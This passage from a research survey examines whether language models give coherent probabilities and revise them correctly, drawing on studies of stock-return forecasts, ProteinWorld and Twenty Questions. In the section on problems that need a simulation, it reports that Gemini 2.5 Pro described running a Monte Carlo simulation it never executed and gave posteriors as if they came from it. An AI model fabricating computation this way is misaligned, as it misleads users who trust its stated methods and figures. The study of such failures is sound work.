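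To see why the two agree, suppose some coherent set of probabilities lies within 0.05 of every stated price. Under those probabilities, each bet at the stated prices has an expected gain of at most 0.05 per unit staked, and so does any package of bets with a total stake of 1. A package's guaranteed profit cannot exceed its expected gain, so it is also at most 0.05. If no coherent set is closer to the stated prices, the minimax theorem, a standard result about contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, shows that the opponent can reach this limit. An arbitrage profit of 0.05 therefore means that at least one stated probability must change by 5 percentage points or more to make the answers coherent.

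An opponent's arbitrage profit can be zero even against a very inaccurate forecaster. The profit also depends on which questions the researcher asks, since an opponent can't exploit the answers to unrelated questions.

### Fifteen models and the stock market

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied this measure to forecasts of stock returns. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. The prompt showed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, each divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary), but did not name the company. They split the next day's possible returns, on the same scale, into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above.

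Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, not counting the impossible and certain ones. Four are single ranges, six are pairs and four are sets of three. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate conversation, as if the questions came from different users, and asked for every probability to four decimal places. They tested 15 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.6, Llama and DeepSeek. Of the 365,100 answers, 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. OpenAI released it just before the sample period, so its training data could not have included the returns. Early trials had also suggested that it was unusually coherent.

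One particularly incoherent set of answers shows how the calculation works. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return from −1 to 0 and 0.3833 to a return from 0 to 1, so it should have given 0.7833 to a return from −1 to 1, but it gave 0.8167. An opponent can buy a third of a contract on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a contract on the wide range for 0.2722. She keeps the difference of about 0.011 wherever the return lands, because one of her narrow contracts pays exactly what she owes if it lands in the wide range, and no contract pays anything if it doesn't. Her profit is only a third of the 0.0334 gap between the probabilities because she has to spread her stake over three bets.

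GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average arbitrage profit of the 15 models, at 0.0021. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimals could account for at most 0.00005 of profit. Mistral Small 3.2, a small open model, had the highest average profit, at 0.1994. Its answers were not much more coherent than answering 0.5 to all 14 questions, which would give a profit of 0.25. The probabilities of the four single ranges would then add up to 2, and each would have to fall by 0.25 to bring the total to 1.

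The models' accuracy varied far less than their arbitrage profits, which differed by a factor of about 100. Their Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Much of this contrast comes from the task, because one day's return is so hard to predict that even a good forecaster can do little better than treat the four ranges as equally likely. Giving each range a probability of 0.25, and adding these up for the wider events, would score 0.214 whatever the market did, slightly better than the least accurate model.

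The models that were more coherent also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. This correlation is uncertain, partly because the accuracy ranking is uncertain. Andrews and Sarkar could tell with 95% confidence which model was more coherent, as measured by arbitrage profit, in 101 of the 105 pairs, but which was more accurate, as measured by Brier score, in only 32. Some of the newer models may also have learned about the 2025 returns in training, which could have improved their accuracy.

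### What makes the answers less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B. When they added 16 questions about combinations of two stocks' returns, such as both falling sharply, the arbitrage profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the original average. Some increase was likely, because extra questions give an opponent more bets to choose from and can never reduce her profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets with equal numbers of questions. In the linked sets, the combinations divided up one range completely, for example by pairing a sharp fall in stock A with each of stock B's four ranges. Those four probabilities must add up to the probability that stock A falls sharply. The other sets used scattered combinations, so no such sum applied. The profit was higher in the linked sets, by 0.00097 for pairs of stocks and 0.0021 for pairs of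 days. The model often got the additional sum wrong.

More information did not reliably reduce the profit. The profit fell when the prompt listed how often past returns had landed in each range, but rose sharply when the model was told to count these frequencies itself and then apply judgment. This is probably because a table gives every conversation the same starting point, while a model that does its own count each time can reach different totals. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a good deal. A headline may justify a higher probability of a rise, but a coherent forecaster would then lower the probability of a fall by the same amount.

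Irrelevant remarks also increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar tested seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most made the answers significantly less coherent. One mentioned that the person had drunk coffee that morning, and another that their phone battery was at 70%. The notes that reduced coherence most were an expression of optimism and a remark that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

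A stray 70% could do this by pulling the answers to opposite questions towards it. Suppose a model would give an event 30% and its opposite 70%, but moves each answer a quarter of the way towards the number in the note. The event rises to 40% and its opposite stays at 70%, so the two add up to 110%. Any number other than 50% would also change the sum.

Randomness explains only a small part of the incoherence. If random variation between conversations were the main cause, averaging several answers would remove most of the incoherence. Averaging five answers per question reduced it only modestly, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number all five times for 95% of the questions.

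All these experiments used one model and one kind of question, and Andrews and Sarkar do not claim that other models would respond the same way. But they chose an unusually coherent model, so its sensitivity to a remark about coffee is hard to attribute to a poor choice of model.

### A pull towards the middle

An older experiment suggests one way in which stable errors can arise. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics and society. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all long outdated. Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. One of these was

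P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*).

This sum has two positive and two negative terms, and it averaged close to zero across the models' answers. Sums with more positive than negative terms came out too high, and the error was about twice as large with two extra positive terms as with one. Psychologists had already found the same pattern in people.

Zhu and Griffiths explain it with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. In this account a judge has a coherent probability *θ* for an event but can consult it only by imagining a few cases, say *N* of them. She knows that a small sample is unreliable, so she moves her estimate towards 0.5. On average she reports

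(*Nθ* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*),

where *β* measures how strongly she pulls her answers towards the middle. With *N* = 8 and *β* = 1, this comes to 0.8*θ* + 0.1. Suppose her underlying probabilities are 0.3 for *A*, 0.2 for "*B* but not *A*" and 0.5 for "*A* or *B*". The first two should add up to the third. She reports 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so they now exceed it by 0.10. Every surplus positive term adds another 0.10.

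The account also predicts that repeated answers vary most when the probability is near 0.5, and the models' answers followed this pattern. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts each imagined case, fits the results equally well. Neither theory shows that a language model literally imagines cases. The formula shows that coherent probabilities can produce incoherent answers if something distorts each answer in the same direction. Averaging many such answers would not help, because the average would be distorted too. The larger models in each family deviated less from the rules, though none followed them perfectly.

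### Whether coherence goes with accuracy

If a forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, some coherent set will have a better Brier score whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Replacing them with 0.55 and 0.45 improves the average score from 0.205 to 0.2025 if the first outcome happens, and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if the second does. The improvement is certain but tiny, even though the original probabilities are plainly inconsistent. Most of a forecaster's error comes from misjudging the event, and making the probabilities coherent does not correct that.

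In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested how closely the two are related in practice. They used ten checks, each based on one rule of probability, with questions drawn from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and from a collection of news articles. Their forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1 models with various prompts, and most were given 5,000 groups of related questions.

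Paleka and colleagues also measured incoherence by the profit an opponent could guarantee, but in a market where prices near 0 and 1 are harder to move. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 whether an event and its opposite are priced at 0.5 and 0.6 or at 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues' measure is more than five times as high for the second pair, because if 0.89 is right, the other price should be 0.11, eleven times as high as 0.01. They counted a failure only when the violation was at least as serious as pricing an event and its opposite at 0.5 and 0.6.

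The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed some of the checks, and how strongly incoherence on each check correlated with worse Brier scores across forecasters. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Check | Rule | Failures by o1-mini (websites / news) | Correlation with Brier score (websites / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
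| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Consequence | An event is no more likely than something it implies | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | | 0.62 / 0.49 |

The conditional check was a good guide to accuracy with both sets of questions, and the negation check was not. This may be partly because a forecaster can pass the negation check with little thought, for example by answering 0.5 to everything. Those answers fail the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. To pass both checks, a forecaster has to relate the two events to each other.

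General ability accounts for part of the relationship, because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with the forecasters' errors on a standard test of general knowledge, and got 0.55 for the websites and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined coherence score therefore predicted accuracy somewhat better than the test did, though with so few forecasters the difference may not mean much.

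Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more coherent. They asked GPT-4o mini a question together with related ones, then replaced its answers with the coherent probabilities that an opponent would use to exploit those answers. This improved performance on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve performance on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts. Training a model on arbitrage penalties therefore might not improve its forecasts, even if coherence and accuracy are correlated across models.

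### One conversation or many

In all the tests so far, each question normally had a conversation to itself. Filbry and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which the model could see its earlier answers. They started from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions about politics, the economy and other current events, and wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules:

- Normalisation: an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
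- Monotonicity: a stricter version of an event cannot be more likely than a looser one.
- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

When the questions were asked in separate conversations, models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Some violations were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026 and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September and an 88% chance that it would do neither.

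When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, Gemini broke a rule in only 3 of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model from Google, in 1. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode, also improved substantially. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules but have no consistent picture of a scenario that carries over from one conversation to the next. They therefore treat the models' numbers as genuine probabilities in their tests of belief revision, which take place within one conversation.

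The rate for separate conversations overstates the problem somewhat. Filbry and colleagues count every deviation, however small, so 0.50 and 0.51 for an event and its opposite would count as much as Gemini's answers on Taiwan. They also let the models choose their words partly at random, which makes small differences likely. A monotonicity scenario has six thresholds and counts as a violation if even one pair is in the wrong order.

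Some of the questions treated as equivalent differ slightly in meaning. One pair asks whether federal courts will "block" restrictions on postal voting and whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking is at least as likely as striking down. Qwen's 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down could therefore be coherent. Gemini's 30% for blocking and 35% for striking down are incoherent whether or not the questions are treated as equivalent.

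Even so, the wording can't explain such a large improvement within one conversation, because both arrangements used the same questions. Andrews and Sarkar's experiments with GPT-OSS-120B also support the idea that asking questions together can help. Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt reduced the arbitrage profit almost to the level of rounding error, and asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced the profit. But pairing events with a weaker logical connection made the answers less coherent than asking about each event alone. The benefit seems to come from seeing events that constrain each other, rather than from seeing more questions at once.

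### Goldstein's argument that models must be incoherent

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models' stated probabilities fail to fit together because of how the models choose their answers. When asked how likely something is, a model gives each possible answer, such as "30%" or "10%", a probability of coming next and then picks one, rather than calculating an expected value and reporting it. Goldstein tries to show that this procedure must sometimes produce incoherent answers, even when the probabilities behind the words are coherent.

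In one example, *A* and *B* cannot both happen, and the model is unsure which of three coherent hypotheses about their chances is correct. The model's probability for an answer is the total weight of the hypotheses that support it.

| Hypothesis | Weight | *A* | *B* | *A* or *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
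| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Suppose the model always picks its most likely answer. It gives 30% for *A* and 40% for *B*, as the first hypothesis implies. For "*A* or *B*" it gives 30%, because the second and third hypotheses both imply that answer and their combined weight of 0.6 exceeds the first hypothesis's 0.4. With contracts that pay $100, the model would buy one on *A* for $30 and one on *B* for $40, and sell one on "*A* or *B*" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would avoid this by reporting the weighted averages, which add up correctly. Picking answers at random according to their probabilities is worse, because the model may then give different answers to the same question.

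The argument depends on two assumptions. The first, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence, is that the model's word probabilities reflect a consistent view of the events, so that its probability of "yes" to a question matches its probability of "no" to the opposite question. He considers this a requirement of ideal rationality. The second is that the model is unsure what number to give and gives no hypothesis a weight of more than one half. Goldstein expects this to hold because developers train models to predict varied human text and penalise overconfident predictions.

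Goldstein makes an exception for a single conversation. A model that can see it gave *A* 30% and *B* 40% may be certain that the next answer should be 70%. The experiment by Filbry and colleagues fits this well. Their models were often incoherent across conversations, as Goldstein predicted, but the stronger ones were mostly coherent within one.

The agreement does not show that his explanation is right. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number five times in a row for 95% of the stock market questions. If its most likely answer to a question had a probability below one half, five identical answers would occur by chance less than one time in 16. The model was therefore nearly certain of its number in most cases, contrary to the second assumption, yet it was still incoherent. It must have reached incompatible estimates for different ranges of returns, which means its views were not semantically coherent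 to begin with.

This matters because inconsistent estimates are a fault that a better model could reduce. All 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested produce text by predicting words, yet their arbitrage profits differed by a factor of about 100, so the method of choosing words cannot explain most of the incoherence. A model that predicts words can also calculate a weighted average in its written reasoning and then, with near certainty, report that number. Goldstein considers a similar possibility, that the model resolves its uncertainty before it assigns probabilities to words, but thinks that training works against this. The stable answers of GPT-OSS-120B suggest otherwise for models that reason before they answer. Goldstein's argument does show that coherent word probabilities alone would not guarantee coherent answers.

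### Incoherent beliefs or no lasting belief

A person who answers 35% to a question and 88% to its opposite might hold contradictory beliefs, might have misreported consistent ones, or might have had no view until asked. Andrews and Sarkar leave open which of these applies to language models. They treat coherence as a property of the answers, which may or may not correspond to beliefs.

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Ku and colleagues apply this distinction to language models and warn that an irrational answer may reflect the wording of the question more than a lack of ability. Gemini's results within one conversation support this warning as far as the rules of probability are concerned, because they show that it can make the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. But being able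 to follow these rules does not mean that Gemini has a probability for a blockade of Taiwan.

Averaging would largely remove random mistakes in reporting a settled belief, but GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence remained. A constant distortion, such as the pull towards 0.5, could still hide coherent beliefs. But that does not easily explain the effect of the irrelevant notes, because a remark about a phone battery should not affect a fixed probability that a share price will fall. It seems more likely that the model works out a number from whatever is in the prompt than that it reports one it already had.

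The model still gives the same answer when it receives the same prompt again, so it has a stable tendency to answer a particular wording in a particular way. But it has no single number for the event that it would give whatever the wording, and this is the fault Ramsey saw in incoherent judges. Asher and Bhar prove that the probabilities models give to strings of words have a similar fault, but their proof does not cover stated probabilities.

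A model's answers may be coherent within one conversation because it makes each new answer fit the earlier ones, not because it has a settled belief. If Gemini were asked first about the blockade, it might say 35%, then 65% for no blockade. If it were asked first about no blockade, it might say 88%, then 12% for a blockade. Both conversations would be coherent, but their probabilities for a blockade would differ by 23 percentage points. Researchers could test for this by reversing the order of the questions and comparing the probabilities. An arbitrage profit calculated separately for each conversation would miss the difference, because it would be zero both times.

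Goldstein suggests thinking of each conversation as a separate agent that forms its views in its first answers and loses them when the conversation ends. He compares this agent to a person whose bets are incoherent unless she remembers her earlier ones and sticks to them. It is unclear whether her first choices create coherent beliefs or override incoherent ones. Some researchers instead look for a model's beliefs in its internal numbers, which could be coherent even when its answers are not. Goldstein replies that these numbers are beliefs only if they guide the model's actions the way beliefs guide a person's.

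A model playing two different roles may not have to give the same probabilities in both, so a disagreement between conversations is not always a fault. This is why Andrews would keep the role fixed. In the experiments described here, the role was fixed and the answers still conflicted. A company that collects forecasts from thousands of separate conversations therefore cannot assume that the forecasts fit together. Filbry and colleagues recommend giving a model an explicit record of its probabilities to carry from one conversation to the next, which could make the answers agree even if the model has no lasting belief of its own.

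## Revising probabilities when evidence arrives

Someone whose probabilities are consistent with one another can still revise them badly when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule specifies how much each new fact should change a probability. A language model can get the rule wrong, make a mistake in the arithmetic, or do both correctly but reach a bad answer because it used the wrong numbers. Recent reasoning models have largely overcome the first two problems, at least when they are given the numbers, but not the third.

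### One coin and three tosses

Suppose a coin is either fair or bent, and a bent coin lands heads 75% of the time. Before any toss, a judge gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, which is her prior. The probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence is its likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into a revised probability, the posterior:

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* given *H*) / P(*E*).

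Here *H* is the hypothesis, *E* is the evidence, and P(*E*) is the sum of each hypothesis's prior times its likelihood. Dividing by P(*E*) makes the posteriors add up to 1.

The first toss lands heads. For the bent coin, prior times likelihood is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and for the fair coin it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total is 0.625, so the posterior for "bent" is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. This becomes the prior for the second toss. A second head raises the probability of "bent" to 0.692, and a tail on the third toss lowers it to 0.529.

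The same calculation is shorter with odds. A head is 1.5 times as likely with a bent coin as with a fair one, and a tail is half as likely. If the odds start even, then after the three tosses the odds that the coin is bent are 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125, or a probability of 0.529, as before. The order of the tosses doesn't change the product, so a judge who saw the tail first should reach the same probability.

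She also shouldn't be able to predict which way her estimate will move on average. Before the first toss, she expects heads with a probability of 0.625 and tails with a probability of 0.375. Heads would raise her estimate to 0.6, and tails would lower it to 0.333. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, is 0.5, the same as her starting estimate.

### How far a revision is from the correct one

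To compare a model's posterior with the correct one, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = Σ *p*(*h*) × log(*p*(*h*) / *q*(*h*)).

The sum runs over the hypotheses *h*, where *p* is the correct posterior and *q* is the model's. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of the correct probability to the model's, weighting each hypothesis by its correct probability. It is zero only if the two posteriors agree.

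If a model assigns 0.9 to "bent" after the three tosses, its KL divergence is 0.529 × ln(0.529/0.9) + 0.471 × ln(0.471/0.1), or about 0.45. If it assigns 1, the divergence is infinite, because that rules out a hypothesis that still has a 47% chance of being true. Filbry and colleagues avoid infinities by replacing zeros with one in a million, which gives about 5.8 here. They chose this form of the measure because it heavily penalizes discarding a hypothesis too early. Under Bayes' rule, later evidence cannot raise a probability of zero.

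### Animals and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues tested how models revise probabilities in two settings. Both tests took place within single conversations, where the researchers had found stated probabilities to be mostly coherent. The first setting is Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model keeps a list of candidates and judges how well each one fits all the answers so far, and the researchers rescale these judgments to add up to 1. Separately, they ask the model how likely each answer would be for each animal, and multiply each animal's likelihoods together. If each of ten answers has a probability of 0.9 for one animal and 1 for another, the first animal should end up with 0.35 times the weight of the second.

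The model is therefore judged against its own likelihoods. If it thinks penguins can fly, it isn't penalized as long as its posterior reflects that mistake. The game departs from Bayes' rule in one respect, because new animals can join the list after the first question, even though their probability should strictly stay at zero.

The second setting, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that does not depend on the model's judgments. Each "world" has eight classes of protein with made-up names and properties, so knowledge of real biology does not help. The prompt gives the prior, how each property varies within each class, and the results of the experiments so far. The model must estimate the probability of each class.

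An ideal Bayesian agent also plays in both settings, choosing its own questions or experiments. Filbry and colleagues compare the probability each player assigns to the true answer, over 40 games in each setting.

All five models tested did badly without reasoning mode. By the end, in both settings, the ideal agent's average probability for the truth was more than 30 percentage points higher than any model's. The weaker models' success in Twenty Questions fell almost to zero. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability. In one simple case, a single measurement should have led to probabilities of 0.967 for the protein Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase, but Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357.

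With reasoning mode on, the same model got this case right. It wrote out the bell curve for each protein and found the curve's height at the measured value. The height was 0.354 for Xylocorein and about 0.012 for Nebulase, so the probability of Xylocorein was 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Across the simple ProteinWorld cases, all three models with a reasoning mode had KL divergences close to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. Gemma 4 31B also stayed mostly consistent in Twenty Questions for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut short when the model ran out of tokens. Models often used up thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer.

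*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) also finds that longer reasoning improves the conclusions models draw from evidence. It finds much smaller gains in choosing which evidence to collect.

### Problems that need a simulation

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the properties depend on one another and the experiments are noisy, so no formula gives the likelihoods. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws many random cases from each hypothesis and averages the probability of the observed result across them.

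Gemini 2.5 Pro set up these problems correctly and named Monte Carlo as the right method. It could not run a program, but the summary of its reasoning describes drawing the samples, and it then reported posteriors as if they came from those samples. The table shows its answers to one problem with two experimental results.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code execution |
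|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

Using its invented simulation, the model gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it stopped inventing output and argued from typical values instead. It ruled out two proteins because they usually have a property with the wrong sign, though their combined probability was 42%. This answer was more honest, but its KL divergence was much worse, at about 4.9 against 1.1, because it gave both proteins zero probability.

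Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million cases for each protein. Its posteriors then differed from the correct ones by no more than sampling noise would explain, and it matched the ideal agent across the hard cases. Filbry and colleagues tested code execution only on this model. Not every reasoning model invents output when it can't run code. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it couldn't and went straight to a rough approximation. Still, anyone who receives a probability "from a simulation" should check that the model ran one.

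Earlier systems were built on the assumption that models could not be trusted to revise probabilities. One system, BED-LLM, asks the model only how likely a given answer is for a given animal, and does the rest of the calculation in ordinary software. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt it and compared it with a single prompt that left the whole procedure to the model. With three current reasoning models, the single prompt worked about as well.

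### Older models and indirect measurements

Other studies report failures that seem to conflict with these results, partly because the models and the ways researchers measured their beliefs differed. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) adapted a 1960s psychology task in which people saw chips drawn from one of two bags and judged which bag they came from. They showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 tosses of a biased coin. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss is (1 + heads so far)/(2 + tosses so far). After 75 heads in 100 tosses, this probability is 0.745. The smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 0.5, while those of the larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

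The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and did not reason before answering. Samanta and colleagues asked them to "Predict the next flip" and used the token probability of "heads" as the model's estimate of the chance of heads. This may make the larger models look worse than they are. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction for every flip is heads, so a model could put nearly all its token probability on "heads" without misjudging the coin. Asking for the probability of heads would show whether a model had misjudged the coin or was just predicting the more likely side.

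The same problem could affect the film-rating test. Larger models were better at identifying which of four types a user belonged to, but their probabilities for the user's next rating were further from the correct ones. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because the models saw only each type's average ratings while the ideal calculation used the full distributions.

The way the evidence arrived also affected the estimates. Small models gave visibly different estimates when the tosses came one per turn instead of in a single list. In a test based on Reddit disputes, models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they talked with a simulated poster than when they read the same facts without taking part in a conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that revisions drift further from Bayes' rule as an interaction gets longer. In the early rounds,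 beliefs read from inside the model follow the rule much better than those the model states.

Some of the more favourable evidence is also weaker than it looks. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger models' revisions agree better with Bayes' theorem, but its score is based on the correlation between actual and expected revisions, which does not measure whether the revisions are the right size. A model that always moved exactly twice as far as it should, on the scale used for the correlation, would get a perfect score.

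### When the model supplies the likelihoods

ProteinWorld includes every likelihood in the prompt, but real evidence rarely comes with stated likelihoods. A doctor who hears about a symptom, for example, has to judge how common it is among people with and without a given disease.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tested models on this kind of problem. They asked a model for its priors and likelihoods over four hypotheses, multiplied them, and measured how far the model's posterior was from the result, a difference they call the information processing gap. They tried several ways of having a model take in evidence. With some, its revisions were nearly Bayesian, and with others it seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation, which implies that the model's own likelihoods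 were wrong.

Suppose two news reports each seem to favour a hypothesis by 4 to 1, and the prior odds are even. Treating the reports as independent gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If the second report merely repeats the first, the right answer is 4 to 1, or 0.8. A judge who habitually gives less weight to a second report, counting it as 2 to 1, arrives at 0.89. She has broken Bayes' rule as applied to her own numbers, but her answer is closer to the right one than 0.94 is. Language models seem prone to treating repeated evidence as independent. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) finds that paraphrases of one document often persuade a model nearly as much as separate documents do.

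Chen and colleagues' results therefore conflict less with those of Filbry and colleagues than the title suggests. Both groups find that a model can revise its probabilities almost correctly under some conditions but not others. ProteinWorld could not have exposed bad likelihoods because the models did not have to supply any. Twenty Questions does use the model's own likelihoods, but they concern questions that usually have a settled answer, such as whether a given animal swims.

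A model can follow Bayes' rule closely because its likelihoods are crude. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a set of psychology experiments on GPT-4o and Claude and finds their posteriors close to what their own priors and likelihoods imply. But in one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. The correct posterior for the other hypothesis is then 100% regardless of the prior, so the model has little to calculate.

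### Real experiments

Tests of likelihoods are most informative when researchers can check the meaning of the evidence against outcomes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from published biological data. Each problem states a hypothesis, such as that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The result of a real experiment, which the model does not see, determines whether the hypothesis is correct.

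GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, both reasoning at length, gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four. Yet their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. Part of the problem was the prior, since half of the hypotheses were true by design and the models' probabilities were generally too low. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration somewhat but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

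Igoe and colleagues therefore also measured the revisions separately from the prior. They compared how much a result changed a model's odds with how much more often the hypothesis then turned out to be true. A score of 1 means the revisions are the right size, and a lower score means the model overreacts. Every model scored below 1. The open model Qwen3-30B scored 0.13 without reasoning, so a result that should have multiplied the odds by 1.3 would typically have multiplied them by about 7.5. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 overreacted less than Qwen3-30B did.

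The models also weighted experimental results differently from biologists. They gave too little weight to experiments with drugs that work by the same mechanism as the one in question, and all the models without special training gave too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effect on the whole genome. A reasoning trace in the paper suggests how a model can make sensible remarks and still give a poor probability. The hypothesis is that a drug lowers a gene's activity, but the drug raised it in two other cell lines. The model writes that this counts against the hypothesis, proposes "0.2 or 0.3", and settles on 0.20. It never estimates how often such results would appear if the hypothesis were true, or if it were false.

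*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning models that search for the best result in a series of experiments. The models' revisions were partly predictable from their earlier beliefs, which should not happen. They overreacted to new evidence and seemed to discard most of their prior after the first new result.

Models do not always overreact to new evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B about an opponent's hand in two-player poker. Its answers were slightly closer to the probabilities implied by the cards alone than to those implied by both the cards and the opponent's bets. To learn from a raise, a player needs some idea of how often people raise with weak cards, which the rules of poker do not specify.

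### The order of the evidence

Reordering independent facts should leave the posterior unchanged, as it did with the three tosses. A language model's design doesn't guarantee this, because the model processes each word's position as well as its meaning. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* gives models equal amounts of evidence for and against what they already believe. The models keep the belief more often when the supporting evidence comes first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown curve from a few points. The Gaussian process ends in the same state whatever order it sees the points in, but the language model's final estimates can depend on that order.

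The order of evidence can have very little effect on current models. Igoe and colleagues placed one persuasive result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in an otherwise identical list of ten. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B gave the result more weight when it came first, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 54%. With reasoning, the shift was only about 1 point. Claude Opus 5 gave the result slightly more weight when it came later, a difference of less than 2 points, and GPT-5.6-Sol showed no clear effect of order. Training can also reduce the effect. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling the evidence made no significant difference to a model trained to copy an ideal Bayesian assistant.

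Igoe and colleagues also paired a supporting result with an artificial mirror image that pointed equally strongly the other way. The effect of the pair should equal the two separate effects combined. For Qwen3-30B without reasoning, the mismatch was large enough to move a probability from 50% to 85%. The mismatch would move it to 59% for Claude Opus 5 and to about 51.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol therefore combined evidence almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. It also barely reacted to the order of the evidence, but its probabilities for the biological hypotheses were no more accurate than always answering 50%.

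## How accurate the probabilities prove to be

The simplest way to test a model's accuracy is to ask it for the probabilities of future events and wait for the outcomes. Several organisations have done this with elections, share prices and court rulings, and have compared the models with unusually good human forecasters. In mid-2025 the forecasters were clearly better, but by the summer of 2026 the best AI systems were about level with them. Those systems do much more than answer a question once, however, and an ordinary chatbot is still some months behind.

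### Calibration error

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a probability of 20% and another ten a probability of 80%, with these results.

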